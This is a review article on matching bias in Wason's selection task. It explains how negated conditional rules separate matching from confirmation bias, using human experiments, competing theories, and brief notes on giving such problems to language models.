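# Matching bias in humans and language models when instructions contain negation

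## The four-card task and how negation reveals matching bias

Matching bias is the tendency to choose the items named in a rule or instruction, whether or not they are negated. When people are asked to check the rule "if there is an A, then there is not a 3", many choose the A and the 3, and many choose the same two if the "not" is removed. Psychologists first described the effect in 1972 while studying how people reason with "if ... then" sentences. In *Matching Bias in Conditional Reasoning*, Evans (1998) reviewed 25 years of research and concluded that the effect was highly robust and that most theories of it failed to explain at least some of the findings.

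Researchers have recently asked the same question about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of the instructions people give these programs are negative, such as to leave out a topic, avoid a word, or pick the entries that do not meet some condition. A model that chose the named item regardless of the negation would fail on these instructions. The puzzle that psychologists used on people helps show what would count as evidence of this error.

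### Wason's selection task

Peter Wason devised the selection task, or four-card task, in 1966. Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008) give a standard version in *Matching bias in the selection task is not eliminated by explicit negations*. Four cards each have a letter on the front and a number on the back. Some lie face down, so the visible sides show A, B, 3 and 4. The rule is that if a card has an A on its letter side, it has a 3 on its number side. The task is to decide which cards you must turn over to find out whether the rule is true or false.

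The answer is A and 4. Only one kind of card can break the rule, namely a card with an A on one side and something other than a 3 on the other. The A might have a 4 or a 7 on its back, so it needs checking. The 4 might have an A on its back, so it needs checking too. The B is harmless, since the rule makes no claim about cards with other letters. The tempting card is the 3. But the rule does not reserve 3s for cards with an A, so a B on the back of the 3 would break nothing, and an A there would merely fit. (All this takes "if" to run one way only. Someone who understood the rule as "A and 3 always go together" would have reason to turn all four cards.)

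Stahl and colleagues report that typically fewer than 10% of people choose A and 4, the correct answer. The most common answers are A alone and A with 3. Wason and Shapiro (1971), in *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*, pooled four early experiments with 128 students. Five of the 128 got it right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, while 46% chose the equivalent of A and 3 and 33% the equivalent of A alone.

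People seem to fail the task even when they know what would break the rule. Wason and Shapiro had 12 students go through 24 cards one at a time, turning each over and judging whether it made the rule true, made it false or had no bearing on it. The students got nearly all of these right, but when they were then given four cards and the same rule, only 2 of the 12 picked the right pair. Another 12 students had to imagine what might be on the back of each card, and 5 of them succeeded. A rule with everyday content helped much more. When the claim was "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car" and the cards showed towns and means of transport, 10 of 16 students solved it, compared with 2 of 16 with letters and numbers. Realistic content generally suppresses matching bias too, for reasons Evans's review found unclear, so most of the argument relies on the letters-and-numbers version.

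### One mistake with two explanations

Wason proposed that people choose A and 3 because they try to verify the rule when they should try to falsify it. Confirmation bias here means choosing the cards that could show the rule to be true. People turn the A and the 3 because finding a 3 behind the A, or an A behind the 3, would seem to support the rule.

People might make the same choices through a simpler process, picking the A and the 3 just because the rule mentions them. Wason and Shapiro had already come close to this idea when they suggested that a meaningless rule might lead people to treat it as a sentence to match against instances. They also wondered whether realistic material stops people from fixating on the cards that the rule mentions.

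Both explanations predict that people will choose A and 3 on the plain rule, so testing more people on it cannot show which explanation is right. Current work on language models has the same ambiguity. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* presents the plain task as a test of confirmation bias. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* uses "matching bias" to mean choosing the card that fits the "if" part and the card that fits the "then" part, which is also the choice that confirmation bias predicts on a plain rule.

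### What happens when the rule contains "not"

Researchers can solve this problem by varying the rule and keeping the cards the same. A "not" can go in the "if" part (the antecedent), the "then" part (the consequent), both or neither, which gives four rules. Psychologists call a design that uses all four the negations paradigm. It separates whether a card shows the item named in one part of the rule from whether the card makes that part true, which always coincide in the plain rule.

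Each card either shows an item named in the rule or doesn't. With these rules, A and 3 are always the named cards, and B and 4 the unnamed ones. Each card also makes the antecedent true (TA) or false (FA), or the consequent true (TC) or false (FC). The logically correct choice is always TA and FC, because a rule is violated when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false. Confirmation bias leads to choosing TA and TC, while matching bias leads to choosing the named cards, whatever their logical role.

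| Rule | Correct cards (TA and FC) | Confirmation bias (TA and TC) | Matching bias (named cards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | A and 4 | A and 3 | A and 3 |
| If A, then not 3 | A and 3 | A and 4 | A and 3 |
| If not A, then 3 | B and 4 | B and 3 | A and 3 |
| If not A, then not 3 | B and 3 | B and 4 | A and 3 |

In the second row, only a card with an A and a 3 breaks the rule "if A, then not 3", so the cards to turn are the A and the 3. Someone who just picks the named items will therefore be right. Someone trying to confirm the rule would wrongly pick the A and the 4, hoping to find an A paired with a number other than 3. Matching also gives the right answer when people have to make up a counterexample instead of choosing cards. *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* explains that people find it relatively easy to falsify "if there is an H then there is not a circle",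 because the counterexample is an H with a circle. Without the "not", they find it harder, because they need an H with a shape the rule doesn't mention, such as a square.

So accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether someone is reasoning logically or matching. A person who always chose A and 3 would be right on one rule in four, but would get every problem right on a test made up only of "if A, then not 3" rules. If scores jump when a "not" is added to the consequent, that points to matching, because the logic has not become easier.

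In *Matching Bias in the Selection Task*, Evans and Lynch (1973) systematically varied the negatives in the rules to test whether people's choices depended on the truth of each rule's parts, as Wason's theory required, or on the values the rule named. They found significant matching on four independent measures. With matching cancelled out, they found no evidence of a verification bias, and people chose the logically correct values most often. This is a bigger problem for Wason's account than evidence of matching alone would have been, because it removes the apparent verification bias that the account was meant to explain.

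Stahl and colleagues repeated the design with far more people than is usual for such studies. In their first experiment, 1,326 volunteers each solved one problem online. The program randomly assigned each volunteer one of the four rules and drew the letters and numbers at random, so "A" and "3" below stand for whichever letter and number the rule named.

With the plain rule, 105 of 336 people (31%) chose A and 3, and 12 (4%) chose the correct A and 4. With "if A, then not 3", 124 of 300 (41%) chose A and 3, which was now correct. Only 10 chose A and 4, the pair that confirmation bias predicts. Adding "not" raised the success rate about tenfold, but it probably did not make people better at logic.

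Choices were more mixed when the rule had a negated antecedent. For "if not A, then 3", 42 of 341 people chose the two named cards, another 42 chose the correct B and 4, and 37 chose B and 3, as confirmation bias predicts. B alone was more common than any of these pairs, with 79 people choosing it. When both parts were negated, 64 of 349 people chose A and 3, 53 chose B and 4, and 29 chose the correct B and 3. Most people therefore did not choose the named pair when the antecedent was negated, and the bias appears instead as a shift in how often they chose each card.

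The bias toward named cards is easiest to see when comparing cards with the same logical role. A named card fills each role under two of the four rules, and an unnamed card fills it under the other two. The figures below are selection rates from Stahl and colleagues' first experiment, averaged over each pair of rules.

| Role of the card | Selection rate when named | Selection rate when unnamed |
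|---|---|---|
| TA (should be turned) | 75% | 57% |
| FA (should be left) | 36% | 15% |
| TC (should be left) | 48% | 25% |
| FC (should be turned) | 53% | 26% |

Within each row, the card's logical role stays the same and only whether the rule names it changes. In every row, the card is selected more often when it is named. For the two number cards, naming roughly doubles the selection rate.

The last two rows of the table, which cover the number cards, also bear on confirmation bias. The letter cards do not help here, because a logical reasoner and a confirming one would both turn the TA card. Averaged over named and unnamed cards, people chose FC about 40% of the time and TC about 37%, whereas a general urge to confirm should have put TC well ahead. This result agrees with what Evans and Lynch found 35 years earlier and leaves little for confirmation bias to explain in this task, at least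 in group averages.

### The matching index

Researchers usually boil these comparisons down to one number for the letters and one for the numbers. The matching index is the selection rate of the named card minus that of the unnamed card, averaged over the four rules. For the letter cards in the same experiment it works out like this:

| Rule | A chosen | B chosen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
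| If A, then 3 | 72% | 17% | +55 |
| If A, then not 3 | 77% | 13% | +64 |
| If not A, then 3 | 33% | 63% | −30 |
| If not A, then not 3 | 40% | 52% | −12 |

The four differences add up to 77 points, an average of about 19, which gives an index of .19. For the number cards, the differences are +32, +38, +12 and +17, which gives an index of .25. Both indices were significantly above zero.

The index is informative because it averages over all four rules. A perfect reasoner would always turn the A under the first two rules and always turn the B under the other two, giving differences of +1, +1, −1 and −1 and an index of zero. The number index would also be zero, both for a person who always reasons correctly and for one who always confirms. The plain rule alone would have given a letter index of .55, mostly because people correctly turn the A. Someone who chose A and 3 every time would score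 1 on both indices, so .19 and .25 are modest. Matching is only part of what people do, and Stahl and colleagues' separate index of logical choices was also well above zero.

A positive index does not prove that people are blind to negation, meaning that they respond as if the "not" were absent. People who were blind in this way would treat all four rules as the plain rule and make the same choices each time. But when a "not" is added before the A and the rest of the rule stays the same, the rate for the A card falls from 72% to 33% and the rate for the B card rises from 17% to 63%, so people do notice a "not" in the antecedent. The evidence for blindness is stronger in the consequent, where the rate for the 3 card hardly changes between "then 3" (50%) and "then not 3" (56%), although the card goes from useless to essential. Several processes could produce that result, however. Blindness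 also need not produce matching. Someone who ignored every "not" but otherwise reasoned perfectly would turn the A and the 4 each time, which gives a letter index of 1 and a number index of −1.

### Implicit and explicit negation

In all the tasks described so far, the cards for negative cases showed a different item. This is called implicit negation, because the reader has to work out that a card reading "B" is a case of "not A". With explicit negation, the negative is written on the card, as in "a letter which is not A".

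The difference matters because the explicit card also has an A on it. If people pick cards by looking for words they have just read in the rule, both letter cards qualify, and the preference for one over the other should shrink. Evans, Clibbens and Rood (1996) made this comparison in *The Role of Implicit and Explicit Negation in Conditional Reasoning Bias*. Explicit negatives weaken matching bias, but researchers dispute whether they eliminate it, and rival theories of the effect make different predictions. When researchers compute the matching index for explicit cards, they still count "a letter which is not A" as the unnamed card, even though the A is printed on it.

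### A warning about p and q

Papers on the task often label the cards p, not-p, q and not-q, but the labels do not always mean the same thing. Wason and Shapiro used plain rules, so q was both the item mentioned in the consequent and the item that made it true. In the rule "if A, then not 3", the consequent mentions 3, but a 3 makes it false. Stahl and colleagues use q for whatever makes the consequent true, so the 3 card is their not-q. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) uses q for the item without its "not", so the same card is q. A reader who carried the labels from one paper to the other would get the result for this rule backwards. Calling the cards "named" or "unnamed", and using TA, FA, TC and FC for their logical roles, avoids the problem.

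*Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens, 2025) uses "matching" more broadly, to describe people judging a whole argument by whether the terms in its conclusion repeat those in its premises. In one example, the premises are that if the tumour disappears then the cancer is cured, and that the cancer is cured. The conclusion is that the tumour disappeared. This does not follow, yet people tend to accept arguments of this form and to reject ones whose terms don't match. This tendency is related to matching bias in the selection task, but the example contains no "not" that people could overlook.

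The negations paradigm is easy to use with a language model because the rule and the cards fit in a written prompt, and the model's reply is a list of cards that can be scored the same way as a person's. Abe and colleagues wrote 160 such problems, 40 for each of the four rule versions, to compare a model's choices with those each bias predicts.

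## The view that named items seem relevant before any reasoning

Jonathan Evans, the psychologist who first described matching bias, thinks it arises because some cards seem relevant as soon as people read the rule, and people give the others little thought. In his view, their choice depends mostly on this first impression and little on testing the rule. His heuristic-analytic theory is named after the quick, unconscious heuristic processes that create the impression and the slower analytic reasoning that may follow.

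The theory explains the four-card task with only two heuristics. In the first, the word "if" prompts people to suppose that the rule's antecedent is true, which directs their attention to the card that makes it true. The second, called the "not" heuristic or the matching heuristic, directs attention to whatever a statement names, even if the statement denies it.

In ordinary talk, a remark containing "not" is still about the thing it denies. Someone who says "I didn't take the train today" is talking about the train. The remark makes most sense if the listener might have expected a train journey, and it leaves open whether the speaker walked, drove or stayed at home. In the same way, "not 3" is a remark about 3. It gives the reader one number to think about and no particular alternative. A reader can understand the phrase and still have 3 in mind, so the theory does not require negation blindness.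 Attending to what a speaker denies is usually sensible. Stahl and colleagues note that Evans and his co-author David Over have suggested that such heuristics may serve people well in everyday life.

### What the two heuristics predict

The heuristics agree when the antecedent is affirmative and conflict when it is negated.

| Rule | Card favoured by "if" | Cards favoured by matching |
|---|---|---|
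| If A, then 3 | A | A and 3 |
| If A, then not 3 | A | A and 3 |
| If not A, then 3 | B | A and 3 |
| If not A, then not 3 | B | A and 3 |

This fits the large online experiment by Stahl and colleagues quite well. More than 70% of people chose the A under the first two rules, where both heuristics favour it. Under the other two, choices split between the A and the B, with the B ahead. The "if" heuristic favours neither number card, so people should choose the 3 more often than the 4 under all four rules, and they did. The theory also explains why people turned the TA card so often. They would do so because "if" made them think of it, whether or not they saw that it could break the rule.

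The original theory also made two claims that are easier to attack: that people judge the relevance of each card separately, so that choosing the 3 does not depend on having chosen the A, and that relevance alone decides the choice. On this view, people think about the cards only to find reasons for picking the ones that already seem relevant. The online results fit the first claim less well. If people judged each card separately, a "not" in front of the A should not have affected their choice of number cards. But the 3 led the 4 by 32 to 38 percentage points when the antecedent was affirmative, and by only 12 to 17 points when it was negated.

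Evans revised the theory in 2006 so that reasoning could affect the choice. In the newer version, heuristics supply a default answer, which analytic reasoning may then accept or overturn. The default often survives because people tend to consider one possibility at a time and keep it unless they find a good reason to drop it. This revision makes the theory more believable but harder to refute, since strong matching can mean that the default survived and weak matching that reasoning overturned it. To test it, researchers need a separate sign of when people are reasoning, such as how long they take.

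### Writing the negation on the cards

If relevance comes from naming, a card with an explicit negation, such as "a letter which is not A", should seem about as relevant as the A card. Evans, Clibbens and Rood tested this prediction.

In their third experiment, nursing students at the University of Plymouth each solved four problems. With implicit cards, the matching index was .73 for the letters and 1.33 for the numbers. The index added together each person's four problems, so it could range from −4 to +4. Dividing by four gives about .18 and .33 per problem, close to the .19 and .25 in the online experiment. With explicit cards, the matching bias disappeared.

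With the explicit wording, people lost their preference for the named cards but did not make correct choices more often. If they had known how to solve the task and only needed help seeing that a card was a case of "not A", they should have solved more of the problems. The heuristic-analytic theory can explain why they didn't, because people can see a card as relevant without knowing whether it could break the rule.

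The experiment's weak point is its size, since only 32 people saw the explicit cards. Stahl and colleagues calculated that a sample this small has an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if the bias is at least medium-sized, about .45 standard deviations. A smaller bias could easily have gone unnoticed, and their much larger replication found that explicit cards reduced matching but did not remove it. Evans's 1998 review, *Matching Bias in Conditional Reasoning*, came out before that replication. It described the effect as almost entirely dependent on implicit negation and concluded that the theories that fared best, including his own, were those in which a negation has a local effect.

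### Making up cases and judging them

Evans first found matching bias in a truth-table task, which does not involve turning cards. Evans and Lynch recall that people in this 1972 experiment had to construct cases that would make a rule true or false, and that they tended to use the values the rule named instead of changing them. In another version of the task, people see finished cases and say whether each makes the rule true, makes it false or has no bearing on it. Both versions are useful here because people do not have to decide which evidence to look for.

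One construction problem produces the error especially often. People have to pick two shapes that break the rule "if the left-hand shape is not a red square, the right-hand shape is a yellow circle". A correct answer has any shape except a red square on the left and any shape except a yellow circle on the right, such as a blue diamond and a green square. Most people put a red square on the left and a yellow circle on the right. This pair cannot break the rule, which only covers cases without a red square on the left. *Helping Reasoners Succeed in the Wason Selection Task* (Rossi, Cassotti and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier study in which 15 people used one or both of the named shapes in this way and only 3 answered logically.

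In *The influence of linguistic form on reasoning*, Evans and colleagues (1999) asked people to construct or identify cases that made a rule true or false. The rules took several forms, including "either ... or" rules and statements about all members of a group. Matching appeared with every kind of rule, but mostly when people were dealing with false cases. Negation blindness doesn't easily explain this, because someone who ignored the "not" in "if A, then not 3" would also get the true case wrong, offering an A with a 3, the one combination that breaks the rule. The result is also hard to explain by attention alone, because the rule names the same items whichever kind of case people are looking for. Perhaps people find true cases easily, and fall back on the named items when they are unsure how to make the rule false.

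The effect is milder when people only have to classify cases. In *People Like Logical Truth*, Nakamura and Kawaguchi (2016) showed 27 Japanese students letter-number pairs and all four versions of the rule, and told them to think carefully and take their time. The figures below show how often the students judged a pair "neither true nor false", the closest option in this task to calling it irrelevant.

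| Logical role of the pair | Both items named | Neither item named |
|---|---|---|
| TA and TC (fits the rule) | 0% | 18% |
| TA and FC (breaks the rule) | 4% | 15% |
| FA and TC | 59% | 84% |
| FA and FC | 57% | 79% |

In every row, people were more likely to dismiss a pair that the rule did not mention. Part of the gap may reflect harder rules, because the columns also differ in whether the antecedent contains a "not", but difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it. Under "if not A, then 3", students dismissed the pair A and 3 59% of the time. Under "if not A, then not 3", they dismissed A and 4 71% of the time. Both pairs make the antecedent false and the consequent true, and the second rule has an extra negative, yet students were better at dismissing the pair whose number the rule did not name. The most common answer was the same in both columns of each row, so naming influenced these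 judgements but did not determine them. The students had no time limit, so the result shows an effect on judged relevance but not that the effect is fast or unconscious.

Explicit negation reduces matching in truth-table tasks too. Evans reported a marked reduction in 1983, and the first experiment by Evans, Clibbens and Rood strongly replicated it with three forms of conditional. The claim that implicit negation contributes to the bias therefore rests on more than the 32 people who saw explicit cards in the selection task.

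### Looking times, speed and confidence

If people reason mainly to justify cards that already seem relevant, they should spend longer considering the cards they choose. Evans tested this in 1996 by having people point a mouse at whichever card they were considering. People did inspect the selected cards for longer, according to the summary in *Inspection times, the change task, and the rapid-response selection task* (Roberts and Newton, 2001). But the pointer may not have been a good guide to attention. Roberts (1998) ran five experiments with the method in *Inspection Times and the Selection Task*, and argued that the mouse pointing could itself have produced the apparent support for Evans.

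Eye tracking avoids that problem and gave a similar result. Ball, Lucas and Phillips (2005), in *Eye-Movements and Reasoning*, found that people looked longer at the cards they selected, even with deontic rules, which concern what people may or must do. The difference was about as large as in studies with ordinary factual rules. However, this link does not show whether looking or choosing came first. People might choose a card because they noticed it, or look at it longer because they had begun to favour it.

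A reanalysis of eye-tracking data from 2003, *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?*, compared the cards that matching favours. People looked at these cards for about the same length of time, but how often they selected each one depended strongly on its logical role. So people seem to need to attend to a card before they choose it, but attending to it is not enough. This counts against the original claim that relevance alone decides the choice, and fits the revised theory, in which people can reject a card that first seemed relevant.

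Time pressure tests the revised theory more directly, because it leaves people less chance to overturn the default. In Roberts and Newton's *Rapid-response versus free-time selection tasks using different logical connectives* (2011), each card appeared for one second and people had one more second to respond. Compared with unlimited time, this increased matching for the standard "if" rules and for "either ... or" rules. It did not increase matching when the cards had explicit negations, although some matching still occurred. The bias that remains with explicit cards may therefore have a different source from the fast one Evans proposed. Rossi and colleagues also point out that in Roberts and Newton's earlier work, hurried answers did not differ radically from unhurried ones. The main change was that people chose the matching 3 card more often.

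People often keep their first answer even when they have plenty of time. One proposed explanation is that the answer comes to mind easily, this ease makes it feel right, and people take the feeling as a sign that they need not think further. In an experiment on this idea, 104 people judged the cards one at a time. They gave a quick answer, rated how right it felt and then had unlimited time to reconsider. Answers consistent with matching bias came faster and felt more right than other answers. People also spent less time rethinking them and were less likely to change them.

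This is some of the best evidence that matching answers are quick and that people rarely question them. It does not establish that the feeling of rightness keeps people from reasoning, because the researchers measured the feeling but did not manipulate it. The ease of an answer might instead make it both feel right and seem to need little checking. Showing one card at a time also makes people judge each card separately, so neither this experiment nor the rapid-response tasks can show that people do so when they see all four cards together.

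### Whether first impressions are sensitive to logic

Evans's theory is simplest if first impressions depend on wording and logic comes in only later. In Nakamura and Kawaguchi's experiment, students rated their feelings about 64 letter-number pairs before classifying any. Each time, a rule appeared for two seconds, then a pair appeared with it, and the students used intuition to report how they felt on a five-point scale with smiling and sad faces.

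The students liked pairs that made the rule true more than pairs that made it false, whether or not the rule named the items. Naming mattered only among the true pairs, which students liked best when the rule named both items and least when it named neither. On a standard measure of effect size, the logical role of the pair scored .18 and naming .01. This is evidence against the view that intuition registers only the named items, but it isn't decisive, because the students could take as long as they wanted over each rating. Liking a pair also differs from choosing a card, where people have to think about what is on the other side.

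Apparent logical intuition can also turn out to be matching. When people rate only how believable a conclusion is, they tend to give higher ratings if it follows logically from the premises, and some psychologists have taken this as a sign of logical intuition. But Ghasemi and colleagues explain that the terms in a valid argument usually match as well. In an earlier experiment, they used invalid arguments to separate matching from validity, and people found the arguments with matching terms more believable than those without.

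Their 2025 study adds training in logic. In the first experiment, 202 students judged 64 arguments, some before and some after a lesson on conditional reasoning. Sometimes they judged whether the conclusion followed, and sometimes only whether it was believable. If belief ratings reflect logic, the lesson should stop people from favouring invalid arguments with matching terms, whereas if they reflect matching, this preference should persist even as people get better at judging validity. This design is good for separating what people can work out from what they do by default, but it bears only indirectly on "not", because the arguments expressed opposites in ordinary words, such as "full" as the opposite of "hungry", and so contained no named item under a negation.

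### Training people to resist the named items

Olivier Houdé and his colleagues propose that people know enough logic for these tasks but fail to hold back the matching answer. *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain* (Houdé and Borst, 2015) reviews the training experiments behind this view. People first tried the problem with the red square and the yellow circle. Those who failed then trained on the four-card task with a plain rule before trying the shapes again.

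One group got a logical explanation together with warnings about the named cards. The experimenter pointed to the A and the 3, told people that concentrating on them was a trap, and had them explain why each matching answer was misleading. The participants then slid each one under a transparent hatched cover to represent holding it back. Another group got the logical explanation without the warnings, and a third only did the shapes problem twice. Only the people who had been warned overcame their errors.

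Houdé and Borst conclude that the errors come from a failure of inhibition, not a lack of logic. The shapes problem cannot fully show this, because the right answer is to avoid both named shapes. Anyone who learned from the training only to avoid whatever is named in the rule would get it right without any logic.

Rossi and colleagues tested that possibility by reversing the order. They gave 60 students the four-card task, then used the shapes problem to train the 42 who failed, half with warnings and half with logic alone. These students then retried the four-card task, where the right answer includes only one of the two named cards, the A. The warnings reduced matching but did not increase correct choices. Rossi and colleagues suggest that students had applied the lesson too strictly and rejected named cards in general. That people can learn to resist the named items gives some support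 to the view that matching is a default they can override. But overriding it did not produce the right answer, and neither did removing the bias with explicit cards.

People who are better at holding back automatic responses also seem to do better on the four-card task. Seyyed Hashemi, Khosrowabadi and Karimi (2022), in *Set-shifting and inhibition interplay affect the rule-matching bias occurrence during conditional reasoning*, gave 30 students the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "blue" printed in red. Scores on the two tasks correlated at .61. But the scores combined speed with accuracy, so the same correlation would appear if some students were quicker and more careful at everything. The example rules also contained no negation, and on such rules matching and confirmation bias lead to the same choices.

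Brain imaging has a similar difficulty. Houdé and colleagues (2000), in *Shifting from the perceptual brain to the logical brain*, scanned people before and after the training with warnings. Activity shifted from visual regions at the back of the brain to prefrontal regions involved in self-control. Only eight people took part, although each served as their own comparison. Rossi and colleagues report that training in logic alone did not produce the shift. The scans show that people did the task differently once they had learned to avoid the named shapes, but not that the first, matching answer was unconscious or that inhibition, rather than some other part of the reasoning, caused the change.

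Jérôme Prado and Ira Noveck used another kind of brain scan while people judged whether pairs such as an A and a diamond verified or falsified rules such as "if there is not a B there is a triangle". The less a pair matched the rule, the more active several prefrontal and parietal regions became, and the weaker the link between one of the prefrontal regions and the visual areas. Houdé and Borst interpret this as the prefrontal cortex suppressing a perceptual bias. Another possible explanation is that working out how an A relates to "not a B" takes more effort. Mike Oaksford argues in *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* that scans alone cannot settle such questions, because researchers interpret a region's activity according to their theory of the task.

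## The view that negation changes how people read and test a rule

Some psychologists attribute matching bias to reasoning. In their view, people take in the "not", and it changes what they think the rule means or how they test it, so they reason their way to the A and the 3. In Evans's original theory, by contrast, those cards seem relevant first, and people reason mostly to justify picking them.

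### Working out what "not A" covers

Mike Oaksford and Keith Stenning proposed in 1992 that people interpret a rule by putting together the pairs it calls for. Stahl and colleagues describe how this could go wrong with "if not A, then 3". A reader first picks out the A and the 3, then works out that "not A" covers all the other letters. Psychologists call these letters the contrast class of A. The reader pairs each of them with a 3 (B with 3, C with 3 and so on). This leaves A as the only letter without a 3, so the reader is tempted to conclude that an A must not have one.

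This conclusion does not follow from the rule, because a card with an A may have any number. But someone who draws it will think a card with an A and a 3 breaks the rule, and will turn over the A and the 3 to look for such a card.

This would explain why most people put a red square next to a yellow circle when they try to break the rule "if not a red square, then a yellow circle". The reader Oaksford and Stenning describe would think the rule forbids that pair. Negation blindness explains the mistake much less well, because someone who missed the "not" would think the rule called for a yellow circle next to a red square, and would have no reason to offer that pair as a violation.

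The account applies only to rules with a negated antecedent, and even with these rules the error is not very common. In the first experiment by Stahl and colleagues, about one person in eight chose the A and the 3 for "if not A, then 3". The largest effect of negation on correct answers came from a different rule, "if A, then not 3", and needs another explanation.

### Testing the opposite of the rule

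Evans himself helped to develop one. He and David Over suggested in 2004 that a "not" in the rule can make people switch to a negative test strategy, in which they test the opposite of the rule they were given. With a plain rule, people check what the rule predicts. With a negative test strategy, they check what its opposite predicts, in just the same way. For "if A, then not 3", it works like this:

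1. The person reads the rule and understands that a card with an A should not have a 3.
2. They form the opposite. According to Evans and Over, most people think the opposite of "if X, then Y" is "if X, then not Y". Here the two negatives cancel, which gives "if A, then 3".
3. They test "if A, then 3" as they would test any plain rule. It predicts a 3 behind the A, so they turn the A. If they think it runs both ways, it also predicts an A behind the 3, so they turn the 3.
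4. If both predictions hold, they conclude that the opposite is true and the original rule is false.

These are the correct cards, but the reasoning behind them is not quite sound, because it could still lead people to the wrong verdict. Suppose the A has a 7 on its back and the 3 has an A. The first card violates the opposite rule, so a negative tester might reject the opposite and accept the original. But the second card has an A and a 3, which refutes the original.

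The second step is also open to question, because people do not always deny a conditional in this way. In one experiment, people told that it was not the case that "if A then B" accepted "if A then not B", but also accepted "if not A then B".

Someone who was blind to the "not" would choose to turn the same two cards as a negative tester. On finding an A with a 3, the negative tester would count it against the rule, while the blind reader would count it in the rule's favour. The selection task ends before the cards are turned, so it cannot distinguish the two. Truth-table tasks can, and their results are evidence against blindness.

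Switching to a rule's opposite does not produce matching with every rule. The opposite of "if not A, then 3" is "if not A, then not 3", and testing it leads people to choose the B and the 4, which the rule does not name. Stahl and colleagues therefore combine the switch with a second idea, that people often take a rule to imply its inverse, which negates both parts. For example, a child who hears "if you don't tidy your room, you can't watch television" will expect to watch television after tidying. On their account, a negated antecedent makes people more likely to infer the inverse.

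The table shows which pair of cards people would choose under each of the two ideas, and the share of people in the first experiment who chose each pair. It assumes that people think the rule applies in both directions. Those who think it applies only from letters to numbers would turn over just one letter card.

| Rule | What people test | Pair they turn | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | The rule itself | A and 3 | 31% |
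| If A, then not 3 | Its opposite, "if A, then 3" | A and 3 | 41% |
| If not A, then 3 | Its opposite, "if not A, then not 3" | B and 4 | 12% |
| If not A, then 3 | The opposite of its inverse, "if A, then 3" | A and 3 | 12% |
| If not A, then not 3 | The rule itself | B and 4 | 15% |
| If not A, then not 3 | Its inverse, "if A, then 3" | A and 3 | 18% |

Unlike matching alone, this explains why the B and the 4 were so popular when the antecedent was negated. It does not explain why another 11% chose the B and the 3 for "if not A, then 3", since neither route produces that choice.

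### Explicit cards as a test of these accounts

Both accounts are about what people do with the rule, so the wording of the cards should not matter much. Someone who tests "if A, then 3" in place of "if A, then not 3" should do so whether the other number card reads "4" or "a number which is not 3". But Evans, Clibbens and Rood reported in 1996 that matching disappeared when the cards stated the negation explicitly, which was a serious problem for both accounts. Oaksford (2002) defended the idea of contrast classes in *Contrast classes and matching bias as explanations of the effects of negation* and called this result the only major anomaly for it.

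Stahl and colleagues ran their second experiment mainly to replicate the result, because they knew of no existing replication. As in their first, each volunteer solved a single problem online, so no one could learn from one problem to the next. The researchers accepted one submission per internet address and excluded anyone who already knew the task or admitted to not answering carefully. The 2,661 participants formed eight groups of 300 to 351, one for each combination of the four rules and two kinds of card. This time the implicit cards carried descriptions too, such as "the letter B".

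| Cards | Matching index for letters | Matching index for numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit negation | .16 | .20 |
| Explicit negation | .05 | .10 |

All four indices were significantly above zero, so some matching remained. People were no more logical with explicit cards than with implicit ones. An index that adds a point for each correct card and subtracts one for each wrong card averaged .31 for explicit cards and .37 for implicit cards.

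The figures in the table come from a later correction, in which Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder explain that they had originally used an incorrect version of the data file. The original article gave .18 and .28 for implicit cards and .12 and .17 for explicit ones. They say their conclusions are unaffected, and some matching does remain. But the original figures suggested that explicit cards removed about a third of the bias, while the corrected ones suggest that they removed about two-thirds of it for letters and half for numbers. Accounts based on interpretation therefore have much more to explain.

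The correction also strengthens the case that the 1996 study was too small. If the true bias with explicit cards was as weak as in the new experiment, a study with 32 people had only a 10% chance of detecting it for letters and a 16% chance for numbers. The chances were probably a little higher in practice, because each person in 1996 solved four problems, which gives a steadier score than one problem.

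Some of the effect that remains with explicit cards may not be matching. The named cards always have an affirmative description, such as "the letter A", and the unnamed cards always have a negative one. People who simply avoided the more awkward negative descriptions would therefore get a positive matching index. To rule this out, researchers would need to give some of the named cards explicit negative descriptions too.

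### Whether people choose each card separately

In the original relevance theory, people judge each card separately, so a better test of the theory is to examine which cards they choose together. The FC card is the 4 under the rule "if A, then 3", which doesn't name it, and the 3 under "if A, then not 3", which does. If naming a card makes it seem relevant by itself, people should choose the FC card more often under the second rule, whatever they do with the other cards.

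They did choose it more often, but almost only when they also chose the A, which is the TA card under both rules. The figures below are from the first experiment by Stahl and colleagues.

| People who chose the FC card | If A, then 3 (FC is the 4) | If A, then not 3 (FC is the 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who turned the A | 30 of 243 (12%) | 141 of 231 (61%) |
| Among those who left the A | 33 of 93 (35%) | 27 of 69 (39%) |

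Most of the increase came from people choosing the A and FC cards and nothing else, whose number rose from 12 to 124. The number choosing the FC card alone rose from 10 to 21, and some other combinations that included it became rarer. People seem to have been choosing the two cards as a pair, since a separate boost to one card would not produce this pattern.

A negative test strategy leads to this pattern. Someone testing "if A, then 3" turns both the A and the 3 because either card could show whether A and 3 go together.

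### The inference-guessing model

With four cards, there are 16 possible selections, from no cards to all four. In *The Abstract Selection Task*, Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) tried to explain how often people make each one. Their inference-guessing model assumes that some people reason about the rule, while others decide on each card separately, with a fixed chance of choosing it regardless of their other choices. This second group might be guessing or judging how relevant each card seems, so this part of the model is compatible with Evans's original theory.

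People who reason about the rule can differ in how they read it. Some think it applies in one direction and others in both. Most reason from letters to numbers, but a few reason from numbers to letters. They may also think that an A guarantees a 3, or that only an A can have a 3 on its back. They may consider just the visible sides or also imagine what could be on the backs. Each combination determines which cards they turn. Someone who reads the plain rule as applying only from letters to numbers, and considers only the visible sides, turns the A alone. If they read it as applying in both directions, they turn the A and the 3. To reach the correct answer by reasoning, they have to read the rule in one direction and also imagine an A behind the 4.

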